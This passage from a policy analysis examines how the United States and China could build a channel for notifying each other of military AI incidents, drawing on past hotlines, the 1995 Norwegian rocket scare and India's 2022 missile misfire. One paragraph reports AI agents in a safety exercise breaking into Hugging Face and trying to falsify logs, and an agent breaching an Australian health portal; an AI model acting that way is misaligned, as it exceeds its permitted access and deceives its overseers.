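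Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), U.S. and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, including past encounters, but they don't use the meetings to report an incident in progress. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose modeling AI incident talks on these meetings. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

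The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) connects senior defence officials by secure voice and, since 2015, video. The official text, the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), specifies 48 hours' notice for an ordinary call, but in a crisis a call "may be requested without advance notice". The other side should answer the request in writing within 24 hours, and may offer a different officer if the one requested is unavailable. The two sides should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the request. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in their proposal for an AI incident channel, report that a call requires 48 hours' notice, which is stricter than the official text.

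Even on this more generous reading, the DTL is a way to schedule a call. The request must name the caller, the person called, the reason and a proposed time. The mechanism is voluntary, and refusing a request within 24 hours would comply with it. The watch team in the drone scenario has eleven minutes to explain eight aircraft, so the DTL would not help them.

The record of use has been poor from the beginning. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days, and Beijing suspended military contacts. Of all the cases, this one most resembles an incident notice, because one government wanted to tell another that it had done serious harm by mistake.

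In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. According to Freeman and McFarland, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Pacific Forum (2022) puts the delay at 24 hours and quotes John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, calling it "the day of phone calls not returned". Elmgren and Koh count the collision among the cases in which calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered, but Pacific Forum reports that nobody used it. If Pacific Forum is right, the collision is evidence that China was reluctant to talk by any route, not that the hotline was faulty.

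In 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Its crew acknowledged the radio messages asking for the drone back but ignored the request. The Defense Telephone Link (DTL), set up eight years earlier, seems to have played no part.

A notable success came in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that President Trump might start a military confrontation before the US election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) to assure his Chinese counterpart that this would not happen. Unofficial contacts had helped by telling the Pentagon about Beijing's fears.

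The most serious recent break came in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China cancelled several sets of military talks, including the MMCA meetings. It left the DTL unused but, as Elmgren and Koh point out, never formally suspended it. The following February, China refused a call from Austin after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

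Contacts resumed in stages. The Watch, a US military magazine, lists a video call between two regional commanders and defence policy talks in September 2024, then an MMCA meeting in Shanghai in April 2025. It reports that none of these contacts produced a reliable crisis link. In November 2025, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that he and Admiral Dong Jun, the Chinese defence minister, had agreed to set up military channels, according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* (2025). Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual, observing that Beijing often negotiates new channels after a crisis and then leaves them unused in the next one.

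China does have some hotlines that work. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes at least six along its disputed border with India, which let battalion and brigade commanders from both sides speak immediately when a confrontation starts. Chinese officers can therefore answer a rival's call quickly, at least when the problem is local and they have permission.

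### Seatbelts for speeding drivers

The best-known explanation for Beijing's silence, which gives Freeman and McFarland's article its title, is that a hotline is like a seatbelt for someone who drives too fast. American aircraft and ships regularly operate close to China to gather intelligence or challenge its maritime claims. One reason for Washington to limit these operations is that a collision could lead to a crisis. A reliable way to calm things down would make the operations less dangerous, so the United States might carry out more of them or move closer. Rules for safe encounters would have a further drawback for Beijing, because they would treat as normal the operations it wants to end.

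Chinese scholars make related arguments. Hu Bo of Peking University, quoted in China Brief, writes that great powers manage crises to prevent accidents, but also to limit their adversary and protect their own freedom of action. Wang Xue of Nanjing University says openly that China refuses and delays calls in order to show resolve and apply pressure. She believes this helps prevent accidental escalation, presumably because it makes the other side more careful.

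The logic is sound, but the effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of a good channel, as an invented example shows. Suppose the United States flies 1,000 surveillance missions a year near China, one in 1,000 ends in an accident, and half of the accidents become serious crises. That is one serious crisis every two years. If a good channel halved the share of accidents that become crises, there would be one every four years, and the United States would have to double its flights to cancel the benefit. A hotline is unlikely to cause that, since the number of flights depends mainly on what Washington wants to know and how many aircraft it has.

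But this counts only crises, and Beijing also objects to the flights themselves. A 10% increase in flights would still leave fewer crises than before, yet Chinese leaders could reasonably see it as a loss. The disagreement is therefore partly about values, and more accurate risk estimates cannot settle it.

American officials answer that their operations are lawful and will continue with or without a hotline, so refusing to talk only makes an accident more dangerous for both countries. They also cite the Cold War line to Moscow, which Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, called "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. Freeman and McFarland add that in 1950 the United States did not ask China whether its indirect warnings that it would enter the Korean War were serious. China did enter, with disastrous results.

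The history gives the American reply some support. The EP-3 was flying near Hainan two years after Jiang had refused Clinton's call and seven years before the DTL existed, so the lack of a dependable line had not kept American aircraft away. This doesn't refute the Chinese argument, since a better line might have led to even more flights. China's lines with India are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they presumably make Indian patrols safer too, and China accepts them. China may do so because its own troops also patrol that border and both armies need protection from accidents, whereas American forces operate off China's coast far more than Chinese forces operate off America's.

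If that is the reason, AI incidents might be easier to discuss than surveillance flights. Both countries are putting AI into their command systems, so either could have a fault to explain. But a channel that looked like a way to make American drone patrols safer would still face the old objection.

Besides the seatbelt argument, Freeman and McFarland describe Chinese strategists who see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, and a political system in which nobody wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Walker and Wehsener report the analyst Tong Zhao's concern that adversaries might use such lines to spread disinformation. These explanations call for different remedies. Agreeing in advance on what an officer may say could shorten a delay caused by the need for approval, but it wouldn't help when a leader wants the other side to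 worry.

The contrast between 2020 and 2023 suggests that Beijing answers when it fears an imminent attack and wants information. China Brief goes further and treats silence as a sign that Chinese leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. This would be a risky rule for an American commander because it rests on a handful of cases, and silence could equally mean that officials are still waiting for instructions.

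Freeman and McFarland conclude that Washington should keep negotiating but stop counting on Beijing to answer in a crisis. They want it to invest in contacts that Beijing is less likely to cancel, such as low-profile meetings between designated officials and exchanges between retired officers. Their model is the regular talks that the two governments kept up from the 1950s until 1971, even though they did not recognise each other and the talks were sometimes little more than shouting matches. This seems the right reading of the record, but it leaves a gap for AI incidents, because a retired general can convey reassurance over several days but not within minutes.

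### How much does routine use explain?

Walker and Wehsener argue that regular use of a channel builds trust and gives both sides a familiar mechanism in a crisis. Several channels fit this pattern. The NRRCs exchange thousands of messages a year and have survived the worst period in US-Russian relations since the Cold War. American and Russian air commanders in Syria also had a line to keep their aircraft apart, and Miller cites press reports that they used it as often as ten or twelve times a day.

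Regular traffic on a crisis channel reveals broken equipment, trains new staff and keeps contact lists up to date. It also makes an incoming message less alarming, since the first message in five years would itself be a sign of crisis.

Two cases fit this pattern less well. The 1963 hotline worked in crises despite carrying very little real traffic. An American position paper quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued that it should generally be for emergencies only, so that other uses would not make it less effective. The hourly tests may have provided the practice that diplomatic traffic otherwise would have. The DTL went unanswered when relations broke down, even though Pacific Forum reports that officials used it regularly for routine communication.

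The larger difficulty is that rivals who want a channel both use it and maintain it. Washington and Moscow could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons, and each feared a surprise attack. That fear gave them a reason to build the NRRCs, send many treaty notices through them, and answer when something went wrong. The heavy traffic and the reliability may therefore both result from the same shared interest. The Syria line has the same problem, because pilots sharing the same airspace needed it every day.

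China accepts routine notification where it sees a benefit. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that Beijing has an agreement with Moscow on announcing missile launches and has agreed to exchange military data every year with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours. An effort to create the same routine with Washington could fail, as the DTL has, because Chinese leaders do not want to be easy to reach in a crisis.

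A fair test of whether routine exchanges make a reluctant government answer would need a channel whose traffic rose or fell for reasons unrelated to how much the two governments wanted it. The suspension of New START comes closest. Russia stopped sending notices under the treaty first, and the United States stopped a few months later, while the line stayed in use. But Moscow chose both to suspend the treaty and to keep the line, so the effect of routine exchanges on a reluctant government remains unknown. The case for including them in an AI channel therefore rests mainly on their low cost and on the faults they are known to prevent, such as untrained staff and broken equipment.

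## Who must be able to send, receive and act on a notice?

In the drone scenario, the watch team ashore knows within a minute that nobody ordered the new route. But knowing this does not authorize anyone on the team to tell a Chinese officer, and a Chinese officer who is told may have no way to make the destroyer's captain wait.

A working channel needs five separate powers. In the sending state, someone must be able to declare an incident, which means deciding that the event meets the trigger and is more than a software problem. Someone must have release authority, the power to approve sending a notice to another state. Someone must also be able to suspend or recall the AI system, since a notice about stray drones is much less useful while they keep coming. In the receiving state, an officer must be able to receive the notice and pass it to the commanders whose forces are involved, and a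 commander must be able to hold back a military response.

The table shows who appears to hold each power today. Much of the Chinese column comes from the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a 2026 manual by Michael Swaine. The manual draws on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and talks with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers, but Swaine still calls the Chinese process "only dimly understood".

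| Power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Operators and their commanders can report a fault upwards; who may declare an AI incident that concerns a rival is not public | Front-line units report to their theatre command; who may declare an incident is not public |
| Release a notice abroad | Unclear: the White House, State Department and Pentagon all have a claim | Party leaders, who approve what the PLA may say |
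| Suspend or recall the system | Operators and commanders, under Pentagon rules on weapons | Not public |
| Receive a notice and pass it on | Depends on the line; no known office for military AI incidents | Foreign ministry or the PLA's international office, depending on the line; the onward route to ships and aircraft is not public |
| Hold back a response | The commander on the scene and every superior up to the president | The commander on the scene and his superiors; in a serious crisis, Xi Jinping |

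### The American line of authority

The US government has said most about the power to suspend a system. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for people to be able to disengage or deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also calls for national security AI to be "steerable and controllable" and orders an update to departmental policy.

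The rule ensures there is an off switch but does not settle who decides to use it. It also concerns weapons, so it does not obviously cover unarmed surveillance drones or the planning software that sent them off course. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A commander may also hesitate to switch off software that others depend on, because suspending Maven to contain one fault could take the shared picture away from many headquarters at once.

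Declaring an incident may also become harder. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. Humans currently initiate actions, but the doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The operator in the drone scenario spots the fault because nobody ordered the turn. Once software routinely initiates actions, an unordered turn is no longer a warning sign, and the operator has to judge whether it fits what the commander wanted. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every decision, but that describes only its current systems.

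Release authority is the least clear of the American powers. In a crisis with China, the National Security Council could coordinate by default, but Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer*, warn that it may have too few staff to manage the Indo-Pacific Command, the defence secretary's office, the State Department and the Beijing embassy. They recommend a defined chain of command that officials can rehearse, with named contacts in each agency. Staff cuts since then have probably made coordination harder. CSIS's *Don’t Blink* reports that President Trump has fired several senior officers and is removing working-level staff across the government.

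The chain of command for uncrewed systems is also changing. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth of the US military's top-level combatant commands (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). In December the Pentagon was still setting deadlines for finalizing the plans (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the new command controls the drones while the Indo-Pacific Command controls the ships around them, each headquarters might expect the other to declare the incident.

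If Chinese forces appear to be attacking an American ship, its captain can wait without asking permission. US rules of engagement give a unit's commander the right and the duty to defend it, and leave much of the judgement about hostile intent to that officer. A Chinese notice would therefore have to reach the captain or a superior who can give the captain orders.

### The Chinese line of authority

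The Quincy Institute expects news of a crisis set off by military action to pass from the front-line unit to one of the PLA's five theatre commands, and then to the Office of International Military Cooperation, which handles the PLA's foreign contacts. That office would probably report to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a party body that Xi chairs. The senior official who runs the commission's own office would probably decide whether to tell Xi, and Xi alone would make the key decisions if the crisis were serious enough.

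Before contacting Washington, Chinese leaders consider who is to blame, whether the event could be an accident, and whether it happened close to Chinese territory or to a major political date. An American notice would give them evidence about whether it was an accident while they were still considering the question. But it could not make them finish sooner, and the Quincy Institute warns Americans against reading China's silence during this period as hostility. The institute also warns that an early call for the two presidents to talk can backfire, because Xi may feel obliged to take a hard line before his officials know what happened.

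An individual PLA officer is usually safest staying silent during a crisis. According to Morris and Marcrum, even senior officers can communicate with a foreign military in a crisis only after civilian party leaders have approved their talking points. Freeman and McFarland point out that direct contact with a foreign government could also expose junior officials to charges of foreign influence.

The process may be faster than it was in 2001. The Quincy Institute thinks that decisions under Xi have probably become somewhat quicker and better coordinated. Insiders say that senior leaders can now probably watch live video from the scene, and that some urgent intelligence can skip the normal route. But lower ranks still tend to delay or hide bad news. If software sent a ship the wrong way, the unit responsible might conceal the fault from its superiors, and Beijing could not then report it even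 if it wanted to. CSIS calls the purges of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, unprecedented since Mao, and they are unlikely to make officers more candid.

### A duty officer who has to ask

If each government appoints a duty officer for AI incidents but gives the officer no power to decide anything, the new post adds one person to the chain. The American watch team would report the stray drones to the duty officer, who would ask the theatre headquarters, which would ask the Pentagon, which would ask the White House. Without the duty officer, the watch team would have started with the theatre headquarters. The chain in Beijing would also be longer if the officer there could only write down the message and wait for instructions.

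Standing authority avoids this. It is written permission to send or forward certain notices without asking first. The permission can be narrow. For example, an American officer might be allowed to say that the aircraft are unarmed and that nobody ordered their course, but not to discuss the cause.

Leaders have reasons to withhold even this narrow permission. A tired officer could report a fault that does not exist, or reveal a weakness that the other side can exploit. In Beijing, any message outside party control is a political problem, whatever it contains. Keeping the permission narrow limits these risks without removing them. But when events unfold in minutes, an officer who has to wait for approval will get it only after the drones have arrived.

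China might find a smaller step easier. Freeman and McFarland discuss Ruhl's idea of a text-based line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior officer could then confirm that a notice had arrived while the leadership worked on its answer. This would help the sender, but it would help the destroyer only if the same officer could also forward the text to the theatre command. China's border hotlines with India suggest that the PLA can grant such limited permissions when it sees a use for them.

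### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The best-known failure of a notice happened entirely on the receiving side. On 21 December 1994, scientists preparing a launch from northern Norway asked the Norwegian foreign ministry to notify neighbouring countries, as they always did. The notice gave a launch window from 15 January to 10 February, according to the Nuclear Museum. A history by EUCOM, the US military's European Command, says thirty countries, including Russia, received the notice.

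On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia saw what looked like a four-stage missile. *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) recounts that its altitude and distance seemed to match those of the Trident II, a nuclear missile that American submarines carry. Norway had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, but this model, the Black Brant XII, was much bigger than the earlier ones and about the size of a Trident. The alarm reached Russia's three nuclear briefcases, including President Yeltsin's.

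Russian observers soon worked out that the rocket was heading away from their airspace. Accounts differ on how close Yeltsin came to ordering a strike. According to Russia Matters, the journalist David Hoffman believes these may have been among the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, while Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a Russian defence ministry research institute, saw no danger, "none at all".

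Nobody has established where the notice stopped. According to the Nuclear Museum, a bureaucratic error probably kept it from reaching Russian officials. But a few days after the launch Yury Fokin, a department head at the Russian foreign ministry, said that his ministry had passed it to the defence ministry on 28 and 30 December (The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*). Fokin had an obvious interest in blaming another ministry, though his dates are specific. If he was right, the notice reached the defence ministry but did not get from there to the radar. Someone in the defence ministry may have filed the letter as routine after six hundred uneventful launches, without noticing that this rocket would be much larger.

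Norway was not at fault in any of these versions, and Fokin himself said that it had followed the usual procedures. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that hours after news of the notice, unnamed defence ministry sources were still saying it was "too soon to tell" whether the launch had been a test of Russia's radar. The Independent reported that the two governments closed the matter as a "misunderstanding" after two meetings in Moscow.

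The same kind of notice worked four years later, in January 1999, when Norway again told Russia about a research launch. The Russian missile force announced that day that it had detected the rocket and confirmed that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Russia may have fixed the route for passing on such notices, or the crews may have remembered the 1995 launch.

Norway had given five weeks' notice, but an AI notice would have only minutes to reach the people who need it. The regular test messages between the NRRCs show that the two centres can reach each other, but not that a message gets from a centre to a radar station or a ship, the step at which the Norwegian notice failed. An AI channel would need occasional drills that send a message all the way to the officer watching the screen.

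### Technical help, and the companies that have it

If someone did file the Norwegian letter as routine, they lacked the knowledge of missiles needed to see that this research rocket would look like a Trident on radar. People who receive an AI notice also need technical expertise. A diplomat who learns that a route planner has accepted a false track will not know whether other drones run the same software, whether a recall is likely to work, or what to ask next. Karson and Koh criticize the existing US-China lines because the staff lack the expertise to judge how significant an AI incident is.

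Finding such a specialist is difficult because of what the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both governments, the people who know most about testing advanced AI often lack the authority to make decisions, while the people with authority lack the knowledge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests leading companies' models under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head four days into the job.

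CAISI may also lack the right knowledge, because its staff study commercial models and the fault in the drone scenario is in a military system. The person who can explain that fault probably works in the military office that bought the software or for the company that wrote it. If Maven malfunctioned, for example, a duty officer might need an answer from a Palantir engineer before knowing what to declare. Military contracts would have to require suppliers to keep someone on call and to report dangerous faults immediately.

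Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that both governments would need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff. Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped on both sides, but they would set up the channel anyway because mature reporting systems may take too long to develop.

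A civilian case from July 2026 illustrates the delay. During a safety exercise, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and tried to falsify the logs. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, and press coverage of it date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The US government therefore could not have learned from the developer whose agents they were until a week after the attack ended.

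Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. The affected party was a foreign government, and a private American company presumably held the records that could best explain the agent's behaviour. Australia is a US ally and the portal was civilian, but if a contractor's agent had entered a Chinese military network, US officials could not have told China anything useful until the contractor informed them.

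### Where to put the channel

In the September 2026 statements that Lonergan quotes, Washington and Beijing do not say which offices would run the planned incident channel. Researchers have suggested several possible hosts for such a channel.

Karson and Koh, writing in mid-2026, offer a civilian option. The State Department would lead on the American side with CAISI's support, and the Chinese foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The State Department already runs the American NRRC, whose director is a diplomat and whose deputy is a senior military officer. In their version, the deputy would come from CAISI, which would add technical knowledge but lose the officer, who is best placed to call a military headquarters. They also hope that the Cyberspace Administration could route notices to technical staff without first sending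 them up the political chain. That hope fits poorly with the evidence on how China handles crises, and the regulator does not command the PLA.

Godek and Elmgren proposed a standing dialogue in September, with a coordinating group and subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists on both the military and the civilian side. For military AI "in the physical world", they would adapt existing defence channels, including the MMCA talks and the DTL. This fits the drone scenario better, because the participants would come from the organisations that fly the drones and command the destroyer. But talks can only be used to agree procedures, and during the incident itself the message would still need a faster channel than the DTL.

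Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who co-wrote Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the hotline would let one government tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Of the proposed hosts, it is closest to the commanders. It would also have all the DTL's difficulties, since the officer who answers would still need party approval to speak. Neither government has publicly endorsed the idea.

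The main argument for civilian hosts is that they should survive political shocks better than military ones. Karson and Koh think that military institutions may be especially sensitive to such shocks, though they concede that no US-China channel is immune. China's cancellation of military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan supports this view, but the same announcement suspended civilian cooperation, including climate talks and work against drug trafficking. Freeman and McFarland recall that China left a working group on cybersecurity in 2014 after the United States indicted Chinese hackers. In 2001 the Chinese foreign ministry failed to take the ambassador's calls. Diplomats and White House officials led the first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but according to the Asia Society the channel did not outlast the change of administration in Washington. By contrast,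 the Russian NRRC is part of the defence ministry and has kept working through the war in Ukraine. These cases are few and their stakes very different, but they suggest that civilian status offers limited protection.

If a purely civilian agency hosts the channel, a notice may not reach the military units that need it. Norway's notice entered Russia through the foreign ministry, and the radar crews never got it. The Quincy Institute believes that coordination between the PLA and the Chinese foreign ministry is probably still weak, and that differences between the two affected how China handled the Belgrade bombing and the EP-3 collision. A notice sent to the foreign ministry in Beijing would depend on that same coordination to reach a ship.

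A mixed arrangement like the American NRRC looks more promising. A civilian office would run the line, with a technical specialist on call and a military officer on every shift who has standing authority to call the theatre command. Washington could staff such an office from existing agencies. Beijing would have to place a PLA officer in a foreign ministry duty room and allow that officer to pass an American message straight to a theatre command before the party leadership has decided how to interpret it.

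## How fast must a notice arrive, and what must it say?

An officer with standing authority to send or forward a notice still has to get it to the right person in time. The time a notice takes is the sum of five steps:

T = detection + diagnosis + approval + transmission and translation + routing at the receiving end

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosis means finding out what. Routing is the last step, getting the notice from the foreign duty room to the commander whose forces are involved. The notice helps only if T is shorter than the time before that commander acts.

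In the drone scenario, the aircraft will be over the destroyer twelve minutes after they turn. Suppose the captain will decide ten minutes after the turn, when they are about seven kilometres away, whether to fire. An operator ashore notices the turn after one minute. Engineers need three minutes to find the fault, headquarters needs four to approve a message, transmission and translation take one, and routing takes three. A full and accurate explanation therefore reaches the captain after 1 + 3 + 4 + 1 + 3 = 12 minutes, two minutes after the decision.

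The alternative is to send a first notice before anyone knows the cause. A duty officer with standing authority could check the basic facts and release a prepared message in one minute. The total is then 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 minutes, and the captain has the notice while the drones are still 20 kilometres away.

All six minutes saved come from the sender's own steps. Routing takes up half of the remaining time, and the sender cannot shorten it. If routing took eight minutes instead of three, the total would be 11 and the notice would again be too late. It would also be too late if the drones flew at 400 kilometres an hour, because they would cover the 40 kilometres in six minutes and arrive at the same time as the notice. The sender also does not know when the captain will decide. Negotiators would therefore do better to set a target for each step and time it in drills than to promise a notice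 "as soon as possible". The DTL's 48 hours apply to a different kind of communication.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile, almost certainly a BrahMos, into Pakistan. None of the published explanations involves AI, but it is a rare real case of one nuclear-armed state needing to explain an accidental launch to another within minutes.

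The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the BrahMos missile's flight from official statements. Pakistan's air force picked up a fast object at 18:43:43 Pakistani time, 104 kilometres inside India. The object flew south-west, turned north-west, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. Pakistan tracked it for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, but had only three minutes' warning before it crossed the border. India could not call it back, because the BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism.

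At a briefing the next day, reported by Dawn (2022), Pakistani officers said the object had flown at 40,000 feet, among airliners flying at 35,000 to 42,000 feet. It damaged property but killed nobody. The officers called it "certainly unarmed" and probably a missile, and left India to explain the rest.

Pakistan may have been wrong about the missile's flight. Indian officials later said the missile had taken off near Ambala, nearly 175 kilometres from where Pakistani radar first saw it. The Federation of American Scientists finds this more likely, since a known BrahMos base is near Ambala. Pakistan's figures are also hard to reconcile. It said the missile covered 124 kilometres of Pakistani territory in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, an average of less than Mach 2, but reported its speed as Mach 2.5 to 3. India could have corrected some of this with a message giving only the place and time of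 launch.

India and Pakistan already had several hotlines that could have carried a notice about the missile. *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Sethi, 2024) describes one between the two armies' directors of military operations that is more than 50 years old and carries a routine exchange every Tuesday. The armies had used it in October 2011, when an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistan in bad weather. The prime ministers have had a hotline since 1989, and in 2004 the governments agreed on another between their foreign ministries to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. As far as the public record shows, nobody used any of these hotlines for the missile. It flew on a Wednesday, so the next routine exchange was six days away.

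The two countries' agreements were less helpful. A 1991 agreement covers accidental violations of airspace. According to War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, it requires the state at fault to investigate promptly and inform the other air force of the results "without delay". A stricter agreement, in a text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires immediate notice of accidents, but only those relating to nuclear weapons, and US intelligence lists the BrahMos as a conventional missile. When an agreement covers only some of the accidents that could be dangerous, officials have a reason not to report the others. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the stricter agreement's latest known five-year extension in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), and that extension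 was also ending at about the time of the launch.

India publicly acknowledged the launch on 11 March, a day after the Pakistani briefing. Its defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). War on the Rocks suggests that India may have hoped Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the debris, or may not have known where it had gone. The last explanation fits what Rajnath Singh, the defence minister, told parliament. He said that the missile left "around 7 pm" Indian time and that India learned later where it had landed, according to FORCE's *Defence Minister Addresses the Parliament on Missile Misfire into Pakistan*. But the launch crew presumably knew at once that a missile had gone, so India could have reported the launch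 and said that it did not know where the missile would come down.

If the missile was launched near Ambala and flew at the speed Pakistan reported, its flight lasted ten or eleven minutes. A notice that took six minutes from launch would have reached Pakistani air-defence officers shortly before the missile crossed the border, while one that took twelve would have arrived a minute or two after the crash.

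Even the slower notice would have been worth sending, because Pakistan's most important decisions came after the crash. The Federation of American Scientists, citing Indian press reports, says that Pakistan grounded all aircraft for nearly six hours and kept front-line bases on alert until 14 March. USIP, a US government-funded institute, mentions later reports that Pakistan prepared a retaliatory strike but held back. According to War on the Rocks, Pakistani authorities considered retaliation until they had inspected the crash site and found no meaningful damage. These accounts come from the press, and neither government has confirmed them in full. If they are right, India had hours to give notice but took two days.

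The timing was also lucky. Three years earlier, during the Balakot crisis, the two countries' air forces were attacking each other's territory, and an unexplained missile would have looked like another attack. India's lawyers later told a court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. They were defending an officer's dismissal, so they had a reason to stress how serious the misfire was.

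India's explanation changed over the following months. Within weeks, officials were talking about human error. In August the air force dismissed three officers for "deviation from the Standard Operating Procedures" (DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022)). It later told the Delhi High Court that the crew knew the missile's combat connectors were still attached to a junction box and failed to stop the launch. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reports that one of the three, Abhinav Sharma, disputes the findings. The Federation of American Scientists adds that India had a financial reason to prefer human error to a faulty missile as the explanation, because it had signed a $375 million contract in January 2022 to sell the BrahMos to the Philippines.

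Pakistan did not accept any of this. On 12 March it summoned India's chargé d'affaires and demanded a joint investigation (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022)). In August it rejected the Indian inquiry and complained that India had never responded to the demand (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan rejects India’s purported closure of the incident* (2022)). An early notice would not have settled that dispute, but it would have given Pakistan one less reason for suspicion. Dawn lists the questions Pakistan put to India, including why India had waited until Pakistan announced the incident and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile.

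In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell*, O'Donnell recommends a protocol for immediate notice of accidental missile launches and adding cruise missiles to India and Pakistan's agreement to announce ballistic missile tests. The misfire did not create enough pressure for a new agreement. Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* argues that this was partly because it never became a crisis.

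### Exchanges that end in seconds

Some incidents end before anyone can type a message. Suppose a ship's air-defence system is in automatic mode and fires at any fast object that comes within five kilometres. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second crosses that distance in five seconds. Two programs defending computer networks could block, probe and disable each other in less time. The fastest notice in the drone scenario takes 360 seconds, and no plausible improvement would reduce that to five.

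Militaries have to build in limits beforehand. They could keep automatic air defence switched off in peacetime, or allow a cyber tool to block an intruder but not to strike back. They could also make software pause for human approval after a set number of moves in response to a rival. In the drone scenario, a rule requiring an officer's approval before any drone came within 30 kilometres of a foreign warship might have prevented the incident.

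The rule might also have failed, because it relied on the software to identify ships, and the software had mistaken the destroyer for a cargo ship. To avoid this, the rule would have to cover every ship, which would make the drones much less useful for surveillance, and commanders would object.

Another option is to send the notices automatically. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* recommends dedicated missile incident channels, de-escalation protocols that commanders authorise in advance, and automated channels for promises not to use nuclear weapons. Automation could shorten transmission, but an automated notice about a fault in a command system might come from the faulty system itself, and Payne's simulated leaders never admitted an accident. A navy is also unlikely to let a rival's message switch off its ships' defences, so a person would still have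 to read the notice, which would add minutes.

Geography limits the cases in which a notice can help. CNDP's *India's Inadvertent Missile Launch Underscores the Risk of Accidental Nuclear Warfare*, a reprint from Scientific American, puts the flight time of a missile from India to Pakistan's capital at five to ten minutes. A notice that takes six minutes might or might not arrive before the missile. Minutes matter most with drones and ships, which are slower. After an automatic exchange, but before either side orders the next move, one side can still send a notice to explain what happened.

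### A notice in two stages

The first notice should contain only what the watch team already knows. The follow-up should use the same fields, so the recipient can see at once what has changed. The table shows seven fields filled in for the drone scenario, with invented times. The drones turn at 18:04 UTC, just after two in the morning in the South China Sea. The duty officer releases the first notice at 18:06, and it reaches the captain at 18:10.

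| Field | First notice, 18:06 | Follow-up, 19:00 |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Eight surveillance drones, unarmed | The same drones, and software ashore that plans their routes |
| Place | Position at 18:06; flying towards your destroyer at 200 km/h | All eight have left the area; the nearest came within about 17 km of your ship |
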